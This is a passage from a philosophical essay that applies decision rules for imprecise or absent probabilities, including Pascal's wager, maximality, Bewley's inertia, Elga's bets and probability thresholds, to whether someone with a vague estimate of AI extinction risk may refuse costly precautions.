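He then applies the three rules to the skeptical agnostic. The expected value of believing is either f1 or infinite, while the expected value of not believing is always finite. Under minimax regret she must believe, because otherwise she could miss out on an infinite expected value. The optimism-pessimism rule gives the same answer, since an average that gives any weight to infinity is infinite. If either rule is right for this choice, Pascal's argument works even against someone whose interval includes zero.

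Maximin is more favourable to her, because it ignores the infinite reward and compares only the lowest values. Duncan doubts that it suits this choice. It can give silly advice, such as preferring a lottery that pays $100 or $200 to one that pays $99 or $10,000. He cites the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable only when the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the worst result of the chosen option is still satisfactory, and the worst results of the rejected options are intolerable. A non-believer can't count on a satisfactory worst result, because God might punish her. If the punishment is infinitely bad, all three rules favour belief unless she gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero.

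If the punishment is finite, the non-believer's expected outcome is worst at the upper end of her interval, x. Under maximin she may refuse to believe only if (f2 × x) + f3 × (1 − x) is at least f1. This requires x to be no greater than (f1 − f3)/(f2 − f3), which is how bad false belief is divided by how bad punishment is. If punishment is twice as bad as false belief, x must be 1/2 or less, and if it is a thousand times as bad, x must be 1/1,000 or less.

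This ratio has the same form as the break-even probability, which is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Someone who chooses by the worst case may refuse the precaution only if the top of her range is at or below the break-even probability. The bottom of the range, where Hájek's zero is, doesn't affect whether she may refuse.

Neiva compares five decision rules from Troffaes's 2007 survey, *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. He assumes that non-believers face no infinite punishment. If the interval of probabilities for God's existence excludes zero, all five rules require wagering for God, because wagering has infinite expected value at every probability in the interval. If the interval includes zero, the rules give different results.

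| Rule | When a person may choose an option | Wager for God if the interval includes zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Its lowest expected value is at least as high as any other option's lowest | Depends on the finite values |
| Maximax | Its highest expected value is at least as high as any other option's highest | Required |
| E-admissibility | At some probability in the range, it is at least as good as all the others | Permitted; refusing may be too |
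| Maximality | For each other option, there is some probability in the range at which it is at least as good | Permitted; refusing may be too |
| Interval dominance | Its highest expected value is at least as high as every other option's lowest | Permitted; refusing may be too |

Under E-admissibility and maximality, the agnostic may refuse Pascal's wager if, in a world without God, life without belief is at least as good as life with it. Neiva thinks whether this is true is partly an empirical question, and Pascal's original argument did not depend on the answer.

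### What a range protects at finite stakes

Neiva points out that infinite rewards hide most of the differences between these rules. When every outcome has a finite value, the answer depends on the size of the stakes and the width of the range. This applies to the scientist because the loss from AI extinction is enormous but finite.

Her probabilities range from one in a million to 10 percent, and the invented precaution removes the whole risk at a loss equivalent to 8 million lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive are at stake, refusing the precaution loses 8,000 lives in expectation at the bottom of her range and 800 million at the top. The losses from taking and refusing it are equal at a probability of 0.1 percent. Her range includes lower probabilities, which favour refusing the precaution, and higher ones, which favour taking it.

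Under maximality, she must reject an option only if some single alternative is better at every probability in her range. Neither taking the precaution nor refusing it is better at every probability, so she may do either. E-admissibility also permits both, because each is best at some probability in the range. The two rules always agree when there are only two options.

E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there is a third option, such as a half-measure that would kill 5 million people and remove half the risk. Refusing everything is better than the half-measure if the probability of extinction is below 0.125 percent, and the full precaution is better than the half-measure if the probability is above 0.075 percent. At least one of these conditions holds at any probability, so the half-measure is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. But neither alternative beats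 it across her whole range, so maximality allows her to choose it. Someone who likes compromises may therefore prefer maximality, though she would be choosing an option that isn't best under any of her probabilities.

Troffaes gives a similar example, with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent. One safe bet pays 2.35 whatever happens. Another bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and is better than the safe bet if the chance of heads is above 35 percent. A third pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and is better than the safe bet if that chance is below about 41 percent. The safe bet is therefore never the best one, so E-admissibility rules it out, though maximality allows it. Gamma-maximin, Troffaes's name for maximin applied to expected values, allows only the safe bet, because its lowest expected value is the highest of the six.

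Gamma-maximin, by contrast, requires the scientist to take the full precaution, even though she thinks the probability of extinction might be only one in a million. At the top of her range, the expected loss is 800 million lives if she refuses, 405 million with the half-measure and 8 million with the full precaution. Minimax regret gives the same answer. For a precaution that removes the whole risk, it amounts to comparing the midpoint of her range, about 5 percent, with the break-even probability of 0.1 percent. Under the optimism-pessimism rule, she could refuse only if she gave the best case about 99 percent of the weight.

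If 10^16 future lives are at stake, the break-even probability falls to 8 in 10 billion, far below the bottom of her range. Refusing the precaution loses at least 10 billion lives in expectation, while taking it loses 8 million. The precaution is better at every probability she considers reasonable, from one in a million to 10 percent, so she must take it under all of these rules.

| Rule | One in a million to 10%, 8 billion lives | One in a million to 10%, 10^16 lives | Zero to 10%, 10^16 lives |
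|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Either choice | Take the precaution | Either choice |
| Gamma-maximin (worst case) | Take the precaution | Take the precaution | Take the precaution |
| Minimax regret | Take the precaution | Take the precaution | Take the precaution |
| Maximax (best case) | Refuse it | Take the precaution | Refuse it |

Maximax was the rule most favourable to Pascal, but it is the least favourable to precaution against AI extinction. This is because the wager offers a huge reward for believing, which counts in the best case, whereas extinction is a huge loss from refusing the precaution, which counts in the worst case. The AI argument is therefore closer to the version of the wager that includes hell, and anyone applying results from the literature on Pascal has to allow for that difference.

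### How far the protection goes

With a lower bound of one in a million, the scientist may refuse this precaution under maximality until the stakes exceed 8 trillion lives (8 million divided by one in a million). The interviewer therefore only has to propose a large enough future population, which leaves her in much the same position as Bostrom's Pascal after he has given the mugger a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. She can raise the threshold by lowering the bound, but to still refuse when the stakes are the 10^48 expected lives in the blogger's calculation, she would need a bound no higher than 8 in 10^42, and she would have to consider that a reasonable estimate of the risk from AI.

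The scientist could also hold a range that excludes zero but has no lowest value. Rinard's chapter concerns credences of this kind, such as one that is vague over every probability above zero and below 1/100. Every probability in that range is high enough for Pascal's argument, because the promised reward is infinite. But whatever finite loss the interviewer names, the range contains probabilities below the break-even point, so under maximality the scientist may still refuse. An infinitesimal lower bound, which Hájek and Jackson mention as a way to satisfy regularity, would protect her just as well, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite loss is less bad than any ordinary loss.

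So regularity alone doesn't defeat her at finite stakes. Duncan's objection is harder to avoid. If her range covers every probability between zero and 10 percent and she gets the evidence described earlier, each probability in it rises, but the range still comes as close to zero as before. However strong the evidence, she can find a probability low enough to excuse doing nothing. To meet the objection, she needs a definite lower bound that evidence can raise, but then large enough stakes can defeat her.

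The protection also depends on her choosing by a permissive rule, and she needs a better reason for adopting one than that it lets her refuse. Troffaes doesn't think any one rule is obviously right, but he points out that under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, a person with more definite beliefs has fewer acceptable options, whereas gamma-maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance. This counts against using gamma-maximin to argue for precautions, because it would require someone who knew nothing about AI to take the precaution just as strictly as it would require an expert who was sure the risk was high.

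But the permissive rules have their own problems. Interval dominance is so weak that it can allow an option that is worse at every probability. Suppose the precaution removes only a tenth of the risk, and 10^16 lives are at stake. Taking it is still better than refusing at every probability in the scientist's range. But the expected losses with and without it both run from around 10 billion lives to nearly 10^15 or more, so the two ranges overlap and the rule lets her refuse. Maximality avoids this because it compares the options at the same probability, but it gives a bad result for Duncan's lottery tickets. If the two sets of odds are independent, ticket A might have its best odds while ticket B has its worst, and A would then be better by a dollar. So maximality allows A, which almost nobody would choose.

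Maximality also gives the scientist less than she may want. It allows her to refuse the precaution when 8 billion lives are at stake, but it allows others with the same range of probabilities to take it, so she can't tell them they are making a mistake.

She may do better to focus on her uncertainty about the precaution. Suppose a treaty to slow AI development might lower the probability of extinction by a percentage point, but might also raise it by a tenth of a point by moving the work to less careful developers. Her range for the reduction then includes zero and negative values. This is consistent with regularity, because a reduction is the difference between two probabilities, and two positive probabilities can be equal. It isn't dogmatic either, because evidence about how such treaties work could raise the lower bound above zero. So maximality allows her to oppose the treaty however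 many future lives the interviewer adds. She needs real grounds for thinking the treaty could backfire, but if she has them, she can state a P(doom) of 10 percent and still oppose it.

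## Having no probability at all, and what choices still reveal

Someone who doubts that a treaty would work still has a view of the odds. Masrani did not claim even that much when he would not say whether humanity had more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying out or collapsing within a century. A person with no credence of any kind in AI extinction has a probability gap, and a range would describe her view no more accurately than a single number would. If she has such a gap, she is not hiding a probability when she declines to state one.

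### When part of the sum is missing

Hájek and Jackson find some support in Pascal's own writing for having no probability at all, since he says that reason can decide nothing about whether God exists. They compare the question to the toss of a coin we know so little about that we may have no basis for any probability, even an imprecise one. If God's existence is like that, the expected value of wagering is undefined, and Pascal can't use it to argue for wagering.

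Nothing is larger or smaller than an undefined expected value, so it does not count as low. Hájek and Jackson give the example of someone who puts off Pascal's wager and keeps thinking. Some philosophers hold that people cannot rationally have credences about their own choices while they are still deciding. If these philosophers are right, the expected value of further thought is undefined, and even the infinite expected value of wagering does not exceed it.

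The example precaution removes the whole risk but loses 8 million lives. Refusing it loses p × 8 billion lives in expectation. If p has no value, the interviewer can't show that this expected loss is more than 8 million, even if he raises the stakes to 10^16 lives. Having no probability therefore protects the scientist better than having a range with a positive lower bound, which large enough stakes can always defeat.

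But she also can't show that the loss from refusing is less than 8 million. Without a probability, there is no expected-value case for taking the precaution or for going ahead without it. Someone who declines to give a probability and then says that the likely benefits of AI outweigh the danger is still relying on one.

A probability gap also doesn't affect dominance arguments, as Hájek and Jackson point out about Pascal, who also gave such arguments. One option dominates another if it is at least as good however things turn out, and better in at least one case. We can see that an option dominates without assigning any probabilities. The columns below describe what AI would do if nobody took the precaution.

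| | AI would be safe | AI would cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 8 million lives lost | 8 million lives lost |
| Refuse it | No lives lost | 8 billion lives lost |

Neither option dominates here. If the precaution had no downside, taking it would dominate refusing it, and the scientist would have no excuse for refusing, whatever she said about P(doom). Muratori comes close to this argument because he believes caution has essentially no downside, but the argument fails if the precaution has even a small downside in the "safe" column.

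Without dominance or probabilities, she needs a rule based only on the outcomes. If she chooses the option with the better worst case, she must take any precaution that is less bad than extinction. If she minimizes her greatest possible regret, she must take any that is less than half as bad as extinction. Either rule makes her more cautious than someone who says "one in a million" and can therefore reject the example precaution by expected value, even with 8 billion lives at stake. So having no probability could give her less reason to refuse a precaution than having a very low one.

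A gap is also hard to maintain. Suppose someone asks her whether AI extinction is less likely than a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row, which has a chance of about 0.1 percent. If she says yes, she has an imprecise credence with an upper bound of about 0.1 percent, which is roughly the break-even probability for the precaution. To have a true gap, she would have to refuse every such comparison, even with events that almost never or almost always happen. Masrani's remark that AI doom belongs with the Rapture sounds like such a comparison, though he may have meant only that people believe in both for bad reasons.

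### The charge that the number is only hidden

A critic may ignore what the scientist says and look at what she does. If she votes against the example precaution, she acts as if the probability of extinction were below the break-even point, C/L, which is 0.1 percent with 8 billion lives at stake. The critic concludes that she has a credence after all, and that declining to state it only spares her from defending it.

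The idea that choices reveal credences goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who sketched a way to measure credences in the 1920s. Ramsey starts with an event that a person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin toss. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a book, but doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails or the other way round. Her credence in heads is then 1/2. Ramsey uses even chances to work out how much she values other outcomes. If she is indifferent between one outcome for certain and an even chance of a better or a worse one, the value of the certain outcome is halfway between the values of the other two.

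Once he has a scale of value, he can measure her credence in anything else. If she values every dollar equally and is indifferent between $30 for certain and a gamble that pays $100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 30/100, or 30 percent. The same calculation, with losses in place of gains, gives the break-even probability. Someone who is indifferent between losing C for certain and losing L if AI causes extinction has a credence of C/L in extinction.

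In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott describes Ramsey's theorem supporting this method as somewhat incomplete. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used a more direct measure. He identified a person's credence in a claim with the price at which she would be willing to either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If her price is 30 cents, her credence is 30 percent.

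In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a full representation theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains that he starts from a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. He showed that if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected value, with exactly one assignment of probabilities and a scale of value that is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

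The silent person can reject one of these axioms, completeness, which requires that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. De Finetti's measure also depends on completeness. If she would buy the $1 ticket only below a cent and sell it only above 20 cents, she has no single price that could measure her probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers don't think rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality constrains the judgments people make but doesn't require them to judge everything.

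Even if she rejects completeness, most decision theorists still want her preferences to be coherently extendible, which means that she could complete them without breaking the other rules. Suppose she prefers refusing one precaution that is worth its cost whenever the probability of extinction is above 0.1 percent, but prefers taking another that is worth its cost only above 1 percent. If her values and her beliefs about how well each would work stay the same, no probability is consistent with both preferences, and saying that she has no number doesn't excuse the inconsistency.

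Completeness is a much better axiom for her to give up than others, such as transitivity, which says that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money.

### Keeping the status quo

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986, the economist Truman Bewley drops the assumption that preferences are complete and shows that the remaining axioms yield a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in her set. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she keeps the status quo unless she prefers an alternative. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where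 they don't.

Bewley's rule gives the scientist a good answer to the critic. Her range of probabilities runs from one in a million to 10 percent. If 8 billion lives are at stake, the precaution isn't better at every probability in that range, so she doesn't prefer it and keeps things as they are. The critic is wrong to infer that she secretly thinks the probability is below 0.1 percent, because most of her range is above that.

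A critic could reply that she must either take the precaution or refuse it, and that whichever she does is what she prefers. Bewley objects to defining preference as choice, because this implies that people always do what they want, even when they are forced by threats of violence. He uses preferences to explain some choices and leaves others unexplained.

His theory also fits the fact that people who disagree about uncertain matters seldom bet with each other. Under his rule, two people will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is higher than the other's highest. People with wide probability ranges for AI extinction could therefore argue for years and never agree on a bet.

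The scientist's defence depends mostly on inertia, which Bewley defends as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. It would be equally rational for her to choose an alternative that she can't rank against the status quo. Inertia does at least stop her from paying for a series of swaps that leaves her where she started, because she only makes swaps that she prefers, and those preferences are transitive.

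The scientist's choice also depends heavily on what counts as the status quo. If the status quo is continued AI development, she may refuse the precaution. But if it is a world without very powerful AI, the alternative is building such AI. Suppose the benefits of building it are worth 8 million lives. Building it is then better at some of her probabilities and worse at others, so under the same rule she should not build it.

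Bewley offers three versions of inertia to deal with this kind of problem. In one, an alternative counts as new only if the person had given its appearance probability zero, which hardly fits a technology that people have predicted for decades. In the loosest version, people make rough plans and abandon them only if they have to in order to do better. A company that plans to build powerful AI then has a different status quo from a citizen with no such plans. A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* doubts that AI has any clear baseline without precautions, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them.

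Bewley's formal theory is less useful against Pascalian arguments than his informal rule. Under one of his axioms, an extra benefit in any possible state of the world is an improvement if nothing gets worse in the others. Under another, roughly, a better option stays better after a small enough change. If AI extinction is one of the possible states, these axioms imply that her range of probabilities for it has a lowest value above zero. The interviewer can then name a loss so large that the precaution is better at every probability in her range. To avoid his argument, she must give up one of those axioms as well as completeness.

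### Acting as if something is true

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that even complete and consistent preferences don't show what a person believes. We could represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires of work, but that doesn't make it one. Likewise, representing someone as maximising expected value with a certain credence doesn't show that she has that credence.

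Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and values of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. A representation theorem applied to his preferences would give his old credences and values, which he no longer has. Some people may doubt that such a mind is possible. They reply that ruling it out requires a further assumption about how beliefs and preferences are connected, which needs its own defence.

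Critics argue that psychological evidence counts against the idea that people's choices reveal their probabilities. Some people drive three miles further for petrol that is ten cents a gallon cheaper and spend more on the extra petrol than they save. Many would cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a computer that costs $2,295. Experiments have also found that people regularly violate the axioms needed for the theorems that derive probabilities from choices, including transitivity. A voter who opposes an AI precaution may be acting out of habit or dislike of the people who propose it, and may never have thought about how likely extinction is.

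Ramsey himself moved away from the psychological reading. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript he wrote in 1929, he treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

This is enough to refute the claim that everyone who refuses to state a probability has one in mind. The critic can still use the credence implied by a person's choices to check whether her views are consistent. Someone who agrees that people should choose by expected value, and that the precaution would remove the whole risk, can't consistently vote against it while believing that extinction has a 5 percent chance. She should change her vote or one of those opinions. Someone who doesn't choose by expected value can ignore this argument, though she should be able to say how she does choose.

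Even then, a single choice gives only a bound on the scientist's credence, such as the 0.1 percent for the example precaution. If she also supports a precaution that would remove the whole risk but cause fewer deaths, 80,000, her credence should be at least 0.001 percent. Each further choice might narrow the range, but she would have to make a great many before it came close to a single number.

The bound also depends on her values and on what she expects the precaution to do. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes this as the problem of separating what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice. Suppose the scientist thinks the precaution would restrict people's freedom, and that this would be as bad as another 72 million deaths. The total harm is then equivalent to 80 million deaths. The table shows what her refusal implies if 8 billion lives are at stake.

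| What she thinks of the precaution | Implied credence in extinction if she refuses it |
|---|---|
| Costs 8 million lives, removes the whole risk | 0.1% or less |
| Costs 8 million lives, removes a tenth of the risk | 1% or less |
| Costs the equivalent of 80 million lives, removes the whole risk | 1% or less |
| Costs the equivalent of 80 million lives, removes a tenth of the risk | 10% or less |
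| Does not reduce the risk | Anything from 0 to 100% |

A critic who sees only her vote can't tell which row she is in. He would have to ask what she thinks the precaution would cost and achieve, and her answers could be far more informative than her P(doom).

### Two bets that nobody should refuse together

Elga's (2010) case against imprecise credences, in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, poses a different problem for the silent person because it concerns a series of choices instead of a single one. Elga imagines that someone offers a person Bet A on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and then offers her Bet B on the same claim immediately after she decides. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, she cares only about money, and her opinion of H doesn't change in between.

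| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

If her credence in H is p, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, so it is worth taking if p is below 60 percent. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, so it is worth taking if p is above 40 percent. Whatever precise credence she has, she will want at least one of the bets. But if her credence is the interval from 10 to 80 percent, Bet A's expected value runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and Bet B's from a gain of $10 to a loss of $7.50. Under a permissive rule such as maximality, she may then refuse each bet when it comes and end up with nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed her $5.

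Elga concludes from this that rational credences must be precise. But he doesn't claim that the evidence always supports only one credence, so even if he is right, the scientist might be free to choose among several.

Elga considers several ways to avoid the bad result without requiring precise credences. The bettor could act as if her credence were 45 percent, the midpoint of her interval. But then she must value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and evidence too thin to support an exact credence is surely too thin to support an exact price. Or her interval could shrink when she acts, so that refusing Bet A leaves her with a credence between 60 and 80 percent and she accepts Bet B. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make someone confident that it will rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

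Another proposal is that refusing Bet A commits her to a plan to accept Bet B. Elga compares this with a case where she is offered only Bet B. Bet B has the same possible gains and losses in both cases, and she cares only about money, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in one case and not in the other. He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but refusing both bets isn't.

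Some philosophers accept that she may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi thinks she doesn't have to use the same probability in both decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard of a general who defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at 1:2 odds, and answered that cowards may be rational. Their view is hard to accept when she knows about both offers in advance, because she doesn't need any view of H to see that taking both is better than taking neither.

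*Combining Bets* (2008), a blog post that uses the same dollar amounts, suggests that it can be rational to refuse either bet alone but not to refuse both. This is the more natural view. Elga's objection assumes that any irrationality must lie in one of the two choices considered alone. But she can compare the four possible plans before the first offer, and refusing both bets is a bad plan. In one version of Bewley's theory, people choose among whole plans and rule out any plan that is worse than another on every probability. Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

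Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument fails against one rule. Someone who always maximises her lowest expected value, and knows that she will keep doing so, can foresee that she will accept Bet B if she accepts Bet A, to secure the $5, and refuse Bet B if she refuses Bet A. So she accepts both. Elga notes, though, that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. The rule does not help someone who wants to refuse AI precautions, because it makes her act on the highest probability of extinction in her range.

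Elga's argument does apply to someone who rejects each proposal about AI in turn because she has no probability to assess it with. Suppose one proposal would save 15,000 lives if advanced AI is dangerous and lose 10,000 if it is safe, while another would lose 10,000 if it is dangerous and save 15,000 if it is safe. If she rejects both, she fails to save the 5,000 lives that the two together would have saved in either case. She can avoid this without a P(doom) by considering the proposals together. But few precautions come with a second proposal that offsets their risk in this way, and Elga's case doesn't show that she must accept a precaution that comes without one.

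### Two remarks by Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no method supports the published probabilities of AI extinction, and they don't give a probability of their own. But two of their remarks may seem to reveal one.

They say that restricting AI development is not only unnecessary but "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), and they promise to argue for this in a later essay. The remark compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without them, but doesn't show how high they think the risk is. It would be true if restrictions raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10 percent to 12 percent.

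If Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions are likely to increase existential risk from AI, they must think the risk with restrictions is probably above zero. They therefore can't treat AI extinction as impossible, and they don't have a complete probability gap about existential risk, since they judge one comparison to be more likely than not. Someone can make such a comparison without knowing the level of risk, as when we say that helmets make cycling safer without knowing how many cyclists die. But we have evidence about how helmets work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a comparable model for AI, so they need to explain how they can tell which way restrictions would change the risk.

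The remark also means that a critic can't infer from their opposition to restrictions that they put the probability of extinction below the break-even point. If they expect restrictions to increase the risk, they could oppose them even with a P(doom) of 50 percent.

To oppose restrictions at any P(doom), Narayanan and Kapoor would need to believe that restrictions don't lower the probability of extinction on average. In their remark, they say only that restrictions are likely to raise it, which isn't quite enough. Suppose restrictions have a 60 percent chance of raising the probability by a tenth of a percentage point and a 40 percent chance of lowering it by one point. They are then likely to increase the risk, but on average they lower it by about a third of a point.

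In their other remark, they describe Lina Khan's P(doom) of 15 percent as "about a thousandfold higher" than what they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. A thousandth of 15 percent is 0.015 percent, or about 1 in 6,700. That is roughly the level they would call techno-optimist, but they don't say that the label fits them, so it doesn't follow that their own credence is 0.015 percent or less. It would follow, at least roughly, if they consider themselves techno-optimists.

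The remark does show that they can use these numbers to tell a reassuring view from a worrying one. In the forecasting tournament they discuss, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with a strong forecasting record. Even 0.38 percent is about 25 times too high for their label. They say that if they trusted such estimates at all, they would trust the lower ones, and that even those may be vast overestimates. This suggests that they think the risk is low, though they say only "may be" and add that nobody can know for sure.

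A credence of 0.015 percent would not settle what governments should do either. If only the 8 billion people now alive are at stake, it would justify refusing the example precaution, but it would also justify a precaution that removed the whole risk and took fewer than 1.2 million lives.

In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk of AI extinction if forecasts of that risk are as unreliable as they say. If they can't be confident, the reader argued, it isn't clear whether governments should restrict AI development or leave it unrestricted.

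Narayanan and Kapoor propose that policies should suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. A policy that is worth having at negligible risk, and that also reduces the risk, is worth having at any probability. But the proposed test rules out any precaution that would do more harm than good if AI is safe, even one that would be well worth taking at a 1 percent probability of extinction. A government that insisted on the test would treat such precautions just as it would if it were sure that the risk was negligible.

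Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in a footnote, where they say the burden of evidence is asymmetric. Anyone who wants governments to restrict freedom because of a risk estimate, whether high or low, must justify that estimate. This is like Bewley's inertia, with the freedom to develop AI as the status quo. Their reason for choosing that status quo is political, since they think governments owe people a justification for coercion. It is a serious reason to demand evidence from those who want restrictions, and it doesn't depend on the risk being low. But it doesn't support their claim that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely, which needs evidence as much as the forecasters' claims do.

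## Ways to resist fanaticism that do not need silence

Narayanan and Kapoor demand that advocates of restrictions justify their numbers, but this doesn't give the scientist an answer when the interviewer multiplies her probability by the size of the future. If she rejects or amends the rule that people should choose by expected value, she can say "one in a million" and still turn down the example precaution, which would mean losing 8 million lives.

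Someone who states a probability of AI extinction could still resist Pascal's-mugging arguments by ignoring very small probabilities, limiting how much any outcome can matter, or giving less weight to estimates with little evidence behind them. Philosophers have worked out each of these replies in some detail, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have revived the idea. Suppose the scientist ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 100,000. She tells the interviewer that AI extinction has a one-in-a-million chance, and he multiplies this by 10^16 future lives. She answers that she counts the chance as zero, so the product is zero however many future lives he assumes.

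Smith argues that every sensible rule already lets people ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero. Because people have limited time and computing power, no rule can require perfect precision, so they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold close to zero. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, objects that the same reasoning would eventually let people ignore every outcome. If every rule has to tolerate small errors, so does the new rule about the threshold, and people may then ignore outcomes with probabilities up to twice the threshold, then three times, and so on.

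Smith's principle may not help the scientist anyway. As Wilkinson reads him, the threshold can vary from one gamble to another, and if a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold can be lower than the probability of the least likely one. Smith mainly wanted to deal with games that have infinitely many possible payoffs. To block the interviewer's argument, the scientist needs a fixed threshold for every choice, like the one the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon endorsed.

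A common defence of expected value is that someone who takes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly end up with an average result close to its expected value. Monton replies that people live only once, and not for long enough to average out their luck on very improbable prizes. Wilkinson grants this some force when people are choosing for themselves, but he thinks moral choices are different, because countless people make them and even fanatical choices turn out well overall if enough people make enough of them. That answer is much weaker for extinction, because averaging relies on the gambles being largely independent, whereas everyone's precautions against AI concern the same event, which can happen only once.

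The simplest version of the rule has a worse problem, which Beckstead and Thomas consider fatal in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). The probability of an outcome depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose the scientist gives AI extinction a 1 percent chance this century, spread evenly over roughly 36,500 days. The chance for any particular day is then about 1 in 3.65 million. She would ignore the whole 1 percent risk if she treated extinction on each day as a separate outcome, but not if she treated extinction this century as a single outcome.

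Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. An outcome belongs to the bad tail if the chance of something at least that bad is below the threshold, and to the good tail if the chance of something at least that good is below it. People compare options by their expected value outside the tails, and look at the tails only to break ties. Dividing extinction into days no longer makes a difference, because the chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction is still 1 percent.

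But the repair also weakens the scientist's reply, because the relevant probability is now that of extinction from any cause. If she thinks a pandemic or a nuclear war has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity, extinction isn't in the tail, and a further one-in-a-million chance from AI counts in full.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that the threshold also gives odd results. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can outweigh any sure good if the prize is large enough, so the rule forbids some long shots and requires nearly identical ones. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. They acknowledge that a vague threshold might make this less jarring.

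A threshold also ignores why a probability is small. Hájek and Jackson describe a case from the philosopher Kaczmarek, in which a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives. She will release it if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but handing over the wallet seems much more reasonable than it does with Pascal's mugger. Lowering the threshold won't necessarily separate the two cases, because the difference seems to come from what we know about snow and about muggers.

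Another philosopher, Petra Kosonen, accepts that ignoring tiny probabilities would protect people from Pascal's mugging, according to an online *Summary* of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. But according to Hájek and Jackson, she objects that anyone who ignores them is open to a money pump, a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

A lottery with a million tickets and one winner shows how this could happen. For each ticket, someone offers the scientist a cent now in exchange for a promise to pay $100,000 if that ticket wins. The chance of having to pay is one in a million, which is below her threshold, so she takes the cent. If she does this for every ticket, she collects $10,000 and is certain to pay out $100,000.

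She can avoid this trap by counting the bets she already holds. Once she has ten, her chance of having to pay is 1 in 100,000, which is too high for her to ignore. But then whether she may ignore a risk depends on which other risks she is already running, and she needs a way to decide which risks to count together. The same question arises with a long series of AI projects that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, since a thousand of them would together carry a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

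### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

The scientist could instead keep every probability, however small, and deny that the stakes can grow without limit. Suppose she thinks that each further life lost adds a little less to the badness of a catastrophe, so that no loss can count for more than 100 billion lives. A simple formula for this counts the loss of N lives as N × K/(N + K), where K is 100 billion. Small losses then count almost in full, and very large ones count for close to 100 billion lives.

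| Lives at stake | What they count as | Break-even probability for the example precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.4 billion | 0.11% |
| 10^16 | Just under 100 billion | 0.008% |
| 10^48 | Just under 100 billion | 0.008% |

Without the limit, the break-even probability for 10^16 lives was 8 in 10 billion. With it, the break-even probability never falls below 0.008 percent, or 1 in 12,500, whatever population the interviewer proposes. If she sincerely says "one in a million", she can therefore refuse the precaution.

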